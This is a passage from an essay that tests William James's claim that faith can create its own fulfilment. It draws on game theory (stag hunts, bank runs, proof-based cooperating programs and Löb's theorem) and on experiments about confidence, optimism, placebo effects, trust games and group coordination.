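Repeating the game can make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose there is always a 0.6 chance of another round, and each player either defects every time or cooperates until the other defects. Two conditional cooperators now expect 7.5 each over the series, and two constant defectors expect 5 each. When a constant defector meets a conditional cooperator, the defector expects 7 and the cooperator 4. Conditional cooperation is therefore the better choice if the probability that the other player is a conditional cooperator is greater than 2/3. Skyrms remarks that repetition turns the problem of cooperation into a stag hunt without solving it.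 The players still need to trust each other, but trust can now give them a reason to cooperate.

### Private faith and visible conduct

The stag hunt supports part of James's claim. Suppose a hunter cannot see or speak to her partner, who has a 0.6 chance of hunting stag. If she doubts him and hunts hare, they have no chance of catching a stag. If she convinces herself that the probability is 0.9, she hunts stag and the chance of a catch rises to 0.6, so her faith helps to create the fact, as James said it would. But following James's advice to believe what one wants to be true would lower her expected payoff from 3 to 2.4, because her belief does not change what her partner does.

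If her partner can see her walk to her post and stay there, his best reply is to join her. She can then safely go first, provided she can count on him to notice and work out his best reply. As in James's friendship example, her conduct would persuade him even if she privately doubted him. Going first doesn't help in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, because a partner who sees her cooperate still gets 4 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating.

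On the train, every passenger might be willing to fight if the others did, but think the others are cowards. They would then be robbed even though they had enough courage to resist. The first to stand up could show the others that they were wrong, but the robbers might shoot him before anyone could follow.

It is also puzzling how players reach the better equilibrium, even when they understand the game perfectly. Each should hunt stag if the other will, but this gives neither a reason to expect that the other will. Colman and Gold (2017), in *Team reasoning*, argue that standard game theory cannot explain why people choose the outcome that is best for everyone. They favour a theory in which people sometimes ask what would be best for the group and then do their part. A hunter who thinks this way need not start by predicting what her partner will do. She still goes hungry if he does not think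 the same way, so she needs some reason to regard the two of them as a team.

### Merton's bank run

Expectations can ruin a group in the same way. The American sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), and his main example was a run on the Last National Bank in 1932. The bank was fictitious, as the handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) points out, but Merton's readers remembered hundreds of real failures. In his example, the bank is flourishing until a rumour spreads that it cannot pay its depositors. They queue to withdraw their savings, the queue frightens others into joining, and within two days the bank really is insolvent.

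A depositor who leaves her money in the bank is in a similar position to a hunter in a stag hunt. She does well if the other depositors leave theirs in too, and loses her savings if they don't. Once she expects a run, it makes sense to withdraw her money, even if she knows that the rumour behind the run is false.

Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false account of a situation that leads people to act in ways that make it true. In his example of a bank run, the false claim is about the present, that the bank is already insolvent. A rumour that the bank would fail by Thursday would have been true from the start, since people acting on it would have made the bank fail. James's precursive faith need not involve a false claim about the present. His train passengers who believe that the whole carriage will rise against the robbers are making a prediction, and if they all believe it,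 their prediction may have been true from the start.

Merton was mainly interested in racial prejudice. White trade unionists in the United States excluded Black workers, saying they were strikebreakers. Shut out of unions and many jobs, thousands of Black workers took the work that employers offered during strikes, which seemed to the unionists to confirm their opinion. In industries where unions later admitted Black workers, strikebreaking by Black workers almost disappeared. So a belief can fit the facts it has produced and still be badly mistaken about their cause. Checking that a credence equals the resulting chance, as a fixed point requires, would not expose the unionists' error.

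Merton recommended changing institutions to break such circles, because he did not think education or good will would be enough. His evidence came from banking. An average of 635 American banks a year suspended operations in the 1920s, and 2,276 a year in the years around the 1929 crash. In the twelve years after the government set up federal deposit insurance and passed other banking laws, the average was 28. Insurance works like the village's compensation for deserted stag hunters. It raises the payoff of a depositor who stays when others run, and if it covers her in full, she doesn't need to guess what they will do. Merton's figures do not show how much of the fall was due to insurance, since other reforms came in at the same time and many of the weakest banks had presumably already closed.

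Merton tells us that the bank in his story was sound, but in real crises this is much harder to know. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) quotes the economist Paul Krugman's warning about the currency crises of the 1990s, which some researchers had described as self-fulfilling. Krugman thought it was very hard to tell crises that need not have happened from those that reasonable worries about the future had made inevitable. James's confident job-seeker presents the same difficulty.

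### Programs that cooperate when they find a proof

Depositors have to guess what other depositors will do. A computer program could do better if it could read the other player's code. Suppose two programs play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, and each can read the other's source code first. One simple rule is to cooperate only with an exact copy of oneself. Two copies will cooperate, and no defector can exploit them. But the rule is fragile, because adding an irrelevant comment to one copy's code makes the other defect against it (*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, 2016).

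In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues studied a more flexible program, FairBot. It looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if there is one, and otherwise defects. Critch, Dennis and Russell analysed a version that checks only the proofs up to a fixed length.

When two such programs meet, both cooperate, provided that they can search through long enough proofs. This is hard to predict, because each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty members what would happen, roughly 95% guessed that the searches would fail and both programs would defect.

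A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 explains why the two programs cooperate. Suppose a proof system can prove that if a particular statement has a proof in that system, then the statement is true. Löb showed that the system can then prove the statement itself.

1. Take the statement that both programs will cooperate.
2. If this statement has a proof, each program will find it and cooperate. The system can establish this from the programs' code.
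3. The system can therefore establish that if the statement has a proof, it is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, the statement has a proof.
5. Each program finds the proof and cooperates.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step, and Critch and colleagues sketch why it holds. Logicians can construct a sentence, Ψ, that amounts to "if Ψ has a proof, both programs will cooperate". Suppose Ψ has a proof. The system can then prove both Ψ and the fact that Ψ has a proof, and together these prove that both programs will cooperate. The programs find this proof and cooperate. So if Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate. That is Ψ itself, so this reasoning has proved Ψ. Since Ψ has a proof, both programs will cooperate.

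This argument works for whichever action a proof would trigger, not only for cooperation. Critch and colleagues also consider programs that cooperate unless they can prove that the opponent will defect. When two of these programs meet, the same reasoning lets each prove that the other will defect, so both defect, even though their rule sounds more generous.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, confirmed with a computer-checked proof that both programs cooperate. They also corrected one of the 2022 examples, a program that defects if it can prove the statement "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect". Critch and colleagues had said that this program would cooperate with an opponent that always cooperates, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a large enough search, it defects against everyone. If the program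 is going to defect, that statement counts as true in logic because its "if" part is false. A proof that the program will defect therefore also proves the statement that makes it defect, however the opponent behaves.

FairBot cooperates only after it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. If the proof system proves only truths, FairBot can never cooperate with a defector, so Clifford would have had no objection to its trust. James wanted to defend people who trust without any such guarantee.

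Critch and colleagues mention a story by the logician Raymond Smullyan about a cure that works only if the patient believes in it. Smullyan argued from Löb's theorem that the cure is bound to work. The same argument fails for the climber in the pure form of James's leap, because despair fulfils itself as surely as confidence does. Suppose the climber's beliefs were proofs, and he could prove both that believing he will land makes him land and that believing he will fall makes him fall. The theorem would then let him prove that he will land and also that he will fall, so a consistent reasoner could not prove both facts about himself. The programs avoid this problem because they defect by default and need a proof only to cooperate.

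### What the programs must know about each other

This model of a self-fulfilling prophecy assumes that the players are completely transparent to each other. Each program receives the other's real code, which determines what the other will do. Each also needs enough time to find the proof, and Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists the question of how long the search must be as an open problem. Levine adds that people have only partial access to one another's intentions, through cues such as tone of voice and facial expression, and use contracts, treaties and audits to make their commitments credible.

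Critch and colleagues think human institutions might come close to producing cooperation by predicting it. They imagine two organisations, each with staff and policies that will lead it to cooperate once it knows the other will. Inspectors from each organisation thoroughly examine the other, and both organisations then sign a document predicting that they will cooperate. The prediction is supposed to come true because both sides can read it, check the inspection records and see that the other is ready. The document is not a contract, and nobody enforces it. Almost all the work is in putting the policies into practice and letting the inspectors see them. Critch and colleagues also warn that openness could backfire between institutions that cooperate only because they don't understand each other well enough to predict defection.

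They suggest that imperfect knowledge may sometimes be enough, and offer a version in which each program cooperates with probability q if it can prove that the other will cooperate with at least that probability. If q is 0.9, both cooperate at least 80% of the time. But these programs still read each other's code perfectly. They are uncertain about what a known program will do on a given occasion, whereas people are often unsure what sort of person they are dealing with.

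Duclaux and colleagues address that second kind of uncertainty. They proved that if both players can always change what they do without changing what the other observes, then, leaving aside random choices of program, the stable outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game. In a prisoner's dilemma, this means mutual defection. They also simulated cases in between, using eight programs that received partial information about which of the others they faced. In one set of simulations, programs with an 80% confidence threshold for cooperating all ended up defecting when their information removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity. At 48%, they all ended up cooperating. With a 50% threshold, removing 14% of the uncertainty was enough for cooperation, while a 100% threshold required complete transparency.

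James's passengers need to know much less about each other. In a stag hunt, mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium of the ordinary game, so it can survive even if nobody can see what the others are about to do. Each passenger needs only enough evidence about the others to raise his credence above his threshold, and a safeguard that lowers the threshold reduces the evidence he needs.

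## Experiments on confidence and performance

James assumed that a confident climber jumps much better than a doubtful one. If confidence has little effect on the jump, it hardly matters whether the climber is justified in believing beforehand that he will land. Psychologists and economists have tested versions of this assumption on students, athletes, patients and business founders, but not on people whose lives depended on a jump.

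These experiments often report a result as an effect size called d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that the average person in the higher-scoring group outscores about 58% of the other group, and a d of 0.8 means about 79%.

### Whether confidence or success comes first

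The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term "self-efficacy" for people's belief in their ability to succeed at a particular task. Hundreds of studies have found that people with more self-efficacy perform better. But ability could produce both the confidence and the success, as it could for James's job-seeker. Researchers can reduce this problem by following the same people through repeated attempts and checking whether they do better than usual when they are more confident than usual.

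Sitzmann and Yeo (2013), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of the Within-Person Self-Efficacy Domain*, pooled studies of this kind. The correlation between a person's confidence and their next performance was 0.23, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. However, people tend to become both better and more confident with practice, so the two can rise together even if neither affects the other. When Sitzmann and Yeo controlled for this steady trend, the correlation fell to 0.06, which was not statistically significant. The correlation between past performance and later confidence was stronger, at 0.40, and was still 0.30 after the same correction. They concluded that confidence is mainly a product of past performance.

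This is strong evidence against reading the usual correlation, as James might have, as a sign that confidence improves performance. Confidence could still have an effect, because if it is part of the reason people improve steadily, removing the trend also removes some of its influence. The correlation between confidence and later performance also varied with the conditions, from −0.02 to 0.33. To find out what confidence does by itself, researchers have to change it and see whether performance changes.

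### When confidence reduces effort

Vancouver, Thompson and colleagues (2002), in *Two studies examining the negative effect of self-efficacy on performance*, had undergraduates play Mastermind, a game in which players work out a hidden colour code from clues given after each guess. In the first study, they manipulated self-efficacy for 43 of 87 players, and higher self-efficacy led to worse performance in the next game. In the second, with 104 players, self-efficacy made players overconfident about how well they had used the clues, and they made more logical errors.

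Bandura and Locke (2003), in *Negative self-efficacy and goal effects revisited*, rejected the idea that belief in one's abilities could be harmful, and cited nine meta-analyses in which self-efficacy was associated with better performance. Bandura also complained that Mastermind was a guessing game. Vancouver replies in *Response to Bandura* that some players were consistently better at it than others, and that their average confidence and average performance correlated at 0.54. He also points out that when researchers only observe differences between people, they can't tell whether confidence causes performance or the reverse. That seems right, so even nine meta-analyses of such differences could not overturn his experiment. But the experiment covers only a short puzzle in which carelessness hurts performance.

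Yeo and Neal (2006), in *An examination of the dynamic relationship between self-efficacy and performance*, found a similar pattern in a simulated air traffic control task. The same people tended to do worse when they were more confident. Yeo and Neal measured confidence but did not manipulate it, so this is weaker evidence.

In a 2008 experiment, Vancouver and two colleagues separated the decision to start a task from the effort people then put into it. Participants had three minutes to click on as many moving squares as they could. Before each square appeared, they learned its size and chose how long to spend on it, up to ten seconds. They were more likely to skip small squares, which they were less confident of hitting, but when they attempted one, they gave it more time than a large square. Confidence seemed to make people more likely to attempt a task but to put less effort into it.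 However, the small squares were also harder to hit, so participants may have spent longer on them because of the difficulty, not because they were less confident.

Beck and Schmidt (2015), in *Negative Relationships Between Self-Efficacy and Performance Can Be Adaptive*, tested the effect of confidence by giving people false scores. They asked online workers to divide 25 minutes between choosing stocks and solving maths problems. After a practice round, they told some that they had scored 46 out of 50 on the stocks and others that they had scored 22. Among the 74 people in the final analysis, those given the higher score set aside 10.2 minutes for the stocks, compared with 11.6 for the others (d = −0.50). The two groups did about equally well overall. The sample was small, and another 32 people had dropped out or failed attention checks. Still, a person who thinks she is good at one task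 can sensibly save time for another. In an earlier study of students taking a maths test, Beck and Schmidt found that confident students spent less time on each question when time was short and more when they had plenty.

Confidence can also increase effort when ability makes effort more rewarding. Bruhin, Petros and Santos-Pinto (2024), in *The role of self-confidence in teamwork*, tested this with 240 people, mostly students, at the University of Lausanne. Each took a general knowledge quiz and then worked in a pair, clicking to move a tray and catch falling balls. Every click cost money, and a catch earned more for people who had ranked higher on the quiz, but they didn't know their rank. Half took an easy quiz, which led them to overestimate their rank by an average of 1.2 places out of 12. The rest took a hard quiz and underestimated theirs by about half a place. The easy-quiz group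 put in 21.1% more effort than the hard-quiz group, and overconfidence raised the teams' revenue.

The 21.1% is the gap between overconfident and underconfident people, so it doesn't show how either group compares with people who judge themselves accurately. A person's earnings rose with confidence only up to a point, after which the extra clicks cost more than they brought in. The economists had also designed the task so that effort paid better for able people. In the stock-picking task, people with greater ability needed less time, and confidence had the opposite effect.

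Confidence also affects people's choices. In *Confidence and Career Choices*, Barron and Gravert (2019) report an experiment in which raising people's confidence made them more likely to choose a payment scheme that depended heavily on ability. This hurt the low-ability workers, who were like a climber who convinces himself he can make a jump before considering whether to wait for rescue.

### How much people expect optimism to help

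*(Too) Optimistic About Optimism* (Tenney, Logg and Moore, 2015) opens by quoting James's remark that it is wise to believe what one desires. In the first experiments, people recommended more optimism for someone carrying out a decision than for someone still making it, which is also the best advice for James's climber. Later experiments tested whether optimism helps as much as people think.

In one experiment, 102 people took a short practice test in guessing ages from photographs. The researchers then told each person, at random, to expect to get either 70% or 30% right on the real test. Another 48 people, who knew how the experiment worked, predicted how each group would score. The researchers also ran versions with maths questions and with *Where's Waldo?* puzzles, which involve finding one character in a crowded scene.

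| Test | People tested | Actual scores, high and low optimism | Predicted scores, high and low optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing ages | 102 | 42.7% and 39.4% | 60.7% and 46.5% |
| Maths | 203 | 45.3% and 44.0% | 67.3% and 54.9% |
| Maths, second experiment | 301, including a group with no forecast | 38.4% and 45.0% | 64.7% and 50.1% |
| Finding Waldo | 310 | 5.57 and 5.29 out of 12 | 8.14 and 6.08 out of 12 |

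The high-optimism group never did significantly better. In the second maths experiment it did worse, probably because the other group happened to be slightly better at maths from the start. The effect sizes in the other three experiments were 0.24 for guessing ages, 0.06 for the first maths experiment and 0.11 for Waldo. The forecasts did change what people expected. In the age-guessing test, the high-optimism group expected to get 66% right and the low-optimism group 44%, a difference of 22 percentage points, but their scores differed by about 3 points. The researchers then told 60 new people exactly how optimistic each group had been, and these people still predicted a difference of 14 points in scores.

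The samples may have been too small to detect a real benefit. The results for guessing ages and for the first maths test are compatible with a gain of 7 or 8 percentage points, which would matter to someone close to a pass mark. But they are hard to reconcile with the gains of 12 to 14 points that people predicted.

Optimism did affect persistence. In the Waldo experiment, people could give up on a picture at any time, and those in the high-optimism group searched for an average of 15.0 minutes, compared with 12.4 for the others (d = 0.31). But they found only about 0.25 more Waldos on average. Most of these tests were short online exercises with little at stake, so they don't show what persistence might achieve over months of practice.

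In *Not just words!*, Keller and Szakál (2021) tested encouragement on a much larger scale and with real exams. Shortly before an exam, they sent students at the University of Szeged in Hungary an email and a text message praising their past successes and wishing them well. Each of the 15,539 students was due to get the messages before either the first or the second exam, so the same students could be compared with and without encouragement. The trial had a good chance of detecting an effect as small as d = 0.03, but average grades did not change. Encouraged students reported higher self-efficacy, though only some students answered the survey that measured it.

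The trial's two automated messages did not raise average grades. Confidence gained the night before an exam can lead to only a few hours' extra study. Students who were stronger to begin with did get higher grades when encouraged. This might mean that confidence helps people who already have the ability, but the result comes from one subgroup and needs repeating.

### The lucky golf ball

In 2010 the psychologist Lysann Damisch and two colleagues at the University of Cologne reported a much larger effect. They asked 28 students to attempt ten putts from one metre. They told some students that their ball had so far turned out to be lucky, and told the others that everyone had used it. The students with the "lucky" ball holed 6.4 putts on average and the others 4.8 (d = 0.83). In further experiments, students did better at memory and word games when they had their own lucky charm with them.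 They also felt more capable and, in the word game, kept going longer.

Calin-Jageman and Caldwell (2014), in *Replication of the Superstition and Performance Study by Damisch, Stoberock, and Mussweiler*, repeated the golf experiment twice in the United States, with advice from Damisch. They tested 124 students and then 111 more, and moved the target back to 150 centimetres because a pilot group had found the original distance too easy. In the second experiment they also used balls marked with a green clover and exclaimed "Wow!" as they handed them over. The students with these balls felt luckier but putted no better. The combined effect across both experiments was 0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.21 to 0.30.

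Calin-Jageman and Caldwell also combined the golf experiments with similar studies of luck, prayer and famous golfers' equipment. The average effect was 0.40, but one group of effects was large and another was close to zero, and the studies with the strongest designs found no effect. FORRT's *Keep Your Fingers Crossed!*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt to repeat the 2010 work, so the results for the memory and word games remain in doubt, but the original golf result is poor support for James.

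### Teachers' expectations and growth mindset

Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy works through other people's beliefs. *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968) describes how Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson looked for such a prophecy in a Californian primary school. They told teachers that a test had identified children who were about to make rapid progress, but they had picked about one child in five at random. By the end of the school year, the chosen children had gained about 12 IQ points and their classmates about 8. Nearly all of the difference came from the two youngest grades. In first grade, the chosen children gained about 27 points and their classmates about 12.

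Critics soon objected that the test was unsuitable for children so young and had given some of them implausibly low scores at the start. In a 1984 meta-analysis of 18 such experiments, Stephen Raudenbush found an average effect size for IQ of only about 0.11. The effect was larger when teachers received the false information before getting to know the children, and close to zero when they had already taught them for more than two weeks. In *Teacher Expectations and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2005), Lee Jussim and Kent Harber reviewed 35 years of research and put the usual effect in ordinary classrooms at a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2. They concluded that teachers' expectations predict pupils' results mainly because teachers judge pupils fairly accurately. So Antill's example of students who perform as their teacher expects usually holds only to a small degree.

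Lessons in "growth mindset", a term from the psychologist Carol Dweck, teach students that they can develop their intelligence. For a student who thinks that effort is pointless, this should have some of the same effect as being told that they will succeed. *A national experiment reveals where a growth mindset improves achievement* (David Yeager and colleagues, 2019) tested an online lesson of less than an hour on about 12,000 students in 65 American secondary schools. Among lower-achieving students, it raised average grades by 0.10 points on a four-point scale. A trial in about a hundred English primary schools, which the Education Endowment Foundation published the same year, found no gain in reading or maths.

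Two meta-analyses from 2023 disagree about how to interpret such results. Brooke Macnamara and Alexander Burgoyne found an average effect on achievement of 0.05 across 63 studies, and an effect close to zero in the best-designed ones. They suspected that weak designs and researchers' financial interests had inflated the rest. Jeni Burnette and colleagues thought the overall average was the wrong measure, and found benefits mainly among the students most likely to need the lesson. The American trial partly supports them, since its researchers had said in advance that they expected lower-achieving students to benefit. Still, the gain was only a tenth of a grade point, which is worthwhile for a lesson that costs almost nothing but doesn't show that changing a student's beliefs transforms their prospects.

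### Cancer and company founders

Many people believe that a positive attitude helps patients survive cancer. In *Emotional well-being does not predict survival in head and neck cancer patients*, James Coyne and colleagues (2007) followed 1,093 people who had completed a questionnaire on their emotional state when they entered one of two treatment trials. During the study 646 of them died, enough to detect even a modest effect, but patients with better emotional well-being did not live longer. The questionnaire asked more about feelings such as sadness and worry than about whether patients expected to recover. However, Penelope Schofield and colleagues had measured optimism directly in 179 lung cancer patients in 2004 and also found no link with survival.

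Later research on healthy people looks more favourable. *Optimism and Cause-Specific Mortality* (Kim et al., 2017) followed about 70,000 American nurses. The most optimistic quarter were about 16% less likely to die of cancer during the study than the least optimistic quarter. The more optimistic women also tended to start with healthier habits and fewer illnesses, and the researchers could adjust for these differences only imperfectly. Optimism may help people exercise or avoid smoking, which would make them less likely to get cancer, but that would give a patient no reason to think her expectations will affect a tumour she already has. It would also be cruel to suggest that patients who die had not been hopeful enough.

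Optimism may even be a disadvantage for founders. In *Entrepreneurs' Optimism and New Venture Performance* (2009), Keith Hmieleski and Robert Baron surveyed the heads of 201 young American firms, who were on average much more optimistic than most people. The more optimistic they were, the more slowly their firms' revenue and employment tended to grow. The relationship was stronger among people who had founded companies before and in fast-changing industries. Hmieleski and Baron did not change anyone's optimism, so the optimists' firms may have grown more slowly because they were in harder markets. The study also included only people who had started a firm, and some optimism may be necessary to start one.

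### The tasks where confidence helps most

The best evidence for James's claim comes from physical performance, where researchers can change what people expect by giving them a fake treatment. In a typical experiment, athletes swallow an inert capsule they believe contains caffeine, then cycle or lift weights. *Placebo and Nocebo Effects in Motor Performance* (Brietzke, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) summarizes 13 reviews of such research. The reviews' average effect sizes ranged from 0.09, in trials of caffeine and similar supplements, to 0.93, in three small studies of children. One review of 32 studies of athletes and other healthy people estimated the effect at 0.36.

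Expecting to do badly may matter as much. The same review estimated the harm from a fake treatment that people thought would impair them at 0.37, though from only five studies. The true effects may be smaller, because Brietzke and colleagues rated the quality of the reviews as low to moderate, and small studies with striking results are more likely to be published.

The effect may also build up over a course of training. In a small pilot study, *The effects of being told you are in the intervention group* (2023), people who believed they were in the intervention group gained more squat strength than a control group that did the same training. The study does not show whether the belief affected their muscles directly or led them to push harder in each session.

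Outside sport, researchers have better evidence that confidence affects effort than that it affects results. Confidence is most likely to increase effort when people can quit whenever they like, have time to spare, and think their ability will make the effort worthwhile. A doctoral student's work meets these conditions better than an exam the next morning. Confidence may reduce effort when a task mainly requires care or when time is short.

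James's leap is over in seconds, so persistence can't help the climber, and the placebo studies are therefore the closest comparison. Suppose half of a group of climbers would clear a gap without extra confidence. If extra confidence lengthened their jumps by 0.36 standard deviations, about 64 in 100 would clear it, and if the effect were only 0.09, about 54 would. At a wider gap that only 2 in 100 would normally clear, even the larger effect would raise the number to only 4 or 5.

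## Experiments on trust and coordination

In James's friendship example, my trust helps win you over because you notice it and respond. Economists study something similar with trust games, in which one player can risk money on a stranger who is free to keep it. In *The Self-Fulfilling Property of Trust* (2007), Bacharach, Guerra and Zizzo looked for "trust responsiveness", a tendency to repay trust because one believes one is trusted.

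Eighty people in Oxford, mostly students, took part in 160 plays of three games. In each game, if the truster trusted her partner, the trustee, and he repaid the trust, both gained £3. If he didn't repay it, he gained £4.50 and she lost £3. The games differed only in what the players got if she withheld her trust. Before choosing, each truster stated how likely she thought her partner was to repay her. Each trustee saw the average of the other trusters' estimates, then guessed his own partner's estimate.

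| Game | Truster and trustee get, if she withholds trust | Trustees who repaid | Rise in repayment as his guess goes from 0 to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gratuitous | £0 and £3 | 27% | none |
| Kind | £0 and £0 | 40% | 49 points |
| Needy | −£1.50 and £0 | 52% | 70 points |

In every game, a trustee who thought that his partner had no confidence in him had about a 21% chance of repaying her. In the kind and needy games, the chance rose steeply with the confidence he thought she had. In the gratuitous game it didn't rise at all, probably because he would have had his £3 anyway, so her trust did him little or no favour. Bacharach and colleagues suggest that a person may even feel taken for granted when someone he has no reason to like expects a lot of him. James's suitor, who refuses to accept that a woman might not love him, runs this risk.

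Bacharach and colleagues' results also suggest how far trust could bring about the repayment that justifies it. In the kind game, trusting pays only if the chance of repayment is above 50%. If trustees could see exactly how confident trusters were, and trusters kept adjusting their confidence to the repayment rate, the curve fitted to the data implies that confidence and repayment would settle at a fixed point of about 39%, too low for trusting to pay. If trusters were certain of repayment and their partners knew it, about 70% would get their money back, and they would gain £1.20 on average despite being overconfident. In the needy game, the fixed point is about 85%, above the 25% needed for trusting to pay.

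This calculation assumes that the trustees' guesses caused them to repay. But the researchers did not assign the guesses at random, and trustees who already meant to repay may have assumed that their partners expected it. Bacharach and colleagues reply that such assumptions would have produced the same curve in all three games, which is a reasonable but indirect argument. Later researchers told people what their partners expected. Reuben, Sapienza and Zingales (2009), in *Is Mistrust Self-Fulfilling?*, found that people behaved less trustworthily when they saw that little was expected of them. But Tore Ellingsen and three colleagues, in *Testing Guilt Aversion* (2010), found almost no relation between what people expected and how generously their partners treated them. It is therefore uncertain how far strangers live up to one another's trust.

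### Whether expecting cooperation makes people trust

James also assumed that people who expect cooperation will act on that expectation. But a generous person might both expect generosity from others and enjoy taking a chance on them, in which case her expectation would accompany her trust without causing it.

Costa-Gomes, Huck and Weizsäcker (2014), in *Beliefs and actions in the trust game*, separated the effect of a truster's expectations from the effect of her character by randomly changing the amount that the trustee sent back and telling only the truster about the change. Because the change was random, it could alter what she expected but was unrelated to her character. Trusters who had reason to expect more back trusted more, and the effect was about as large as one would estimate from the ordinary correlation between belief and trust.

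This is good evidence that expectations affect what the believer does. It does not show that expectations make themselves true, since the trustee knew nothing about the change and the extra money was real. The trusters were responding to evidence, as Clifford thought believers should.

How sure people are of an expectation may matter too. Two people might both think that a partner is fairly generous, one based on good evidence and the other on a guess. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) predicts that the first will cooperate more often and proposes an experiment to test this.

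### When a hopeful start lasts

The most direct recent test of James's idea is an experiment on hiring. In *The Complementarity Between Trust and Contract Enforcement* (2025), Bartling, Fehr and colleagues set up 37 markets with 629 people, mainly students in Zurich. Each market had seven employers and ten workers, and nearly all ran for 15 rounds. Employers offered a wage and asked for a level of effort from 1 to 9. More effort raised the employer's chance of receiving 100 points instead of 10, but it cost the worker up to 15 points. Workers could always do less than they had agreed to.

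Before the first round, the researchers showed employers real results from an earlier session. Some employers saw that workers had repaid high wages with hard work, while others saw that workers had done little at any wage. This made the first group much more optimistic than the second. The workers saw neither set of results.

| What employers could do | Average effort, optimistic employers | Average effort, pessimistic employers |
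|---|---|---|
| Promise a wage, with no obligation to pay it | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Make a binding wage offer | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Make a binding offer and rehire workers they knew | 5.5 | 3.3 |

When promises were not binding, employers kept only about one in eight, and workers soon stopped responding to them. Optimism made no difference. When offers were binding, optimistic employers offered higher wages. Some workers worked hard in return, but others took the money and did the minimum. High wages lost employers money on average, so they gradually cut them, and most of the benefit disappeared.

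Optimism had a lasting effect only when employers could recognise workers they had hired before. Optimistic employers offered new workers 41 points on average and about 50 to those they chose to hire again, so most high wages went to people who earned them. Effort stayed high until the last few rounds, which came about ten rounds later in two longer markets. Pessimistic employers offered new workers only 13 points. Almost everyone does little for a low wage, so these employers never found out which workers would have worked harder for a higher one. This is close to James's complaint that a person who waits for proof may never get it.

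However, the optimistic employers were only about as hopeful as the workers, who had seen no example. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that undue pessimism does harm than that extra faith helps. Bartling and colleagues also ran five markets in which pessimistic employers could see how every worker had performed, and concluded that strong enough enforcement can replace trust.

### How groups lose their optimism

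James's railway carriage holds many people, and groups have a harder time than pairs. In the best-known experiment on this, van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, put 107 people into seven groups of 14 to 16. In each of ten rounds, everyone chose a whole number from 1 to 7 without talking. A player's earnings in dollars were

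0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest number in the group) − 0.10 × (own number).

Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. But a player who chose 7 when another chose 1 earned only $0.10.

The groups began hopefully, with 33 of the 107 people choosing 7 in the first round and only two choosing 1. After each round, players learned the lowest number in their group, and those who had chosen higher numbers saw that they had wasted money. From the fourth round on, the lowest number in every group was 1, and by the tenth round 77 people were choosing it.

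Pairs who kept the same partner did much better, and most of them settled on 7. Suppose that each player has a 90% chance of choosing 7 and will otherwise choose 1. Choosing 7 then earns more on average than choosing 1 only if the chance that everyone else chooses 7 is above 50%. That chance is 90% with one partner but about 23% with 14 others. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, also attributed the results to players' uncertainty about what the others would do.

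The researchers later removed the charge for choosing a high number, and most people moved up to 7. But when the researchers brought the charge back, the groups slid back to 1. Apparently people who had cooperated when it was safe did not trust each other to keep cooperating once it was risky.

In that game nobody gains by choosing a lower number if everyone else chooses 7, whereas in a public-goods game a player always earns more by giving less. *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001) reports a public-goods experiment with 44 students, who were put in groups of four and given 20 tokens each. Each token given to a common project paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so the giver lost 0.6 tokens while the group as a whole received 1.6. The students wrote down how much they would give for each average amount that the others might give. Half were "conditional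 cooperators", who gave more if the others gave more. About a third gave nothing whatever the others did.

This mix of people is enough to make giving decline even when members start out hopeful. Suppose a group contains one person who never gives and three who each match the other members' average gift in the previous round. If the three begin by giving 12 tokens each, each sees gifts of 12, 12 and 0, so they give 8 in the next round, then 5.3, then 3.6. Even without the free rider, giving would decline if people fell slightly short of matching, as many conditional cooperators in the experiment did. If all four gave 90% of the others' previous average, their gifts would fall by about 61% over ten rounds.

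Most conditional cooperators who match the others' gifts exactly seem to understand the game, rather than copying the others to be safe. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022), in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, tested this by changing the payoffs. Most people who matched exactly in the standard game also did so in other games, but only where matching made the group better off.

### Evidence from 134 villages

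These experiments mostly involved students playing for small sums. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu, 2025) reports a public-goods game with 2,591 villagers in Honduras, who could earn two to six days' income. They played in anonymous groups of five. In each of ten rounds, every player received 12 lempiras and chose how much to put into a common pool, which the researchers doubled and shared out equally. Average giving fell from just over 7 lempiras to about 6, and the number of people giving nothing rose from 165 to 224. The usual decline in giving is therefore not just a result of small stakes.

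The average combines people who mostly gave around 9 lempiras with people who mostly gave around 4. Players rarely switched between these patterns, and they switched from high to low more often than from low to high. A village had about an even chance of ending with high cooperation if 60% of its players had given more than 5.75 lempiras in the first round, and the chance rose steeply above that share.

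Papamichalis and colleagues take this as a sign that early cooperation produces more cooperation, and propose starting with socially well-connected people. But each village's players were divided into separate groups that could not see one another, so villages that started and finished high may have had more cooperative people. Players also didn't know who was in their group, so a person's popularity could not have influenced the others. The estimated influence within groups also depends on the method. One method found that people gave almost one lempira more after the others in their group had given an average of one lempira more, while a simpler method found almost no effect.

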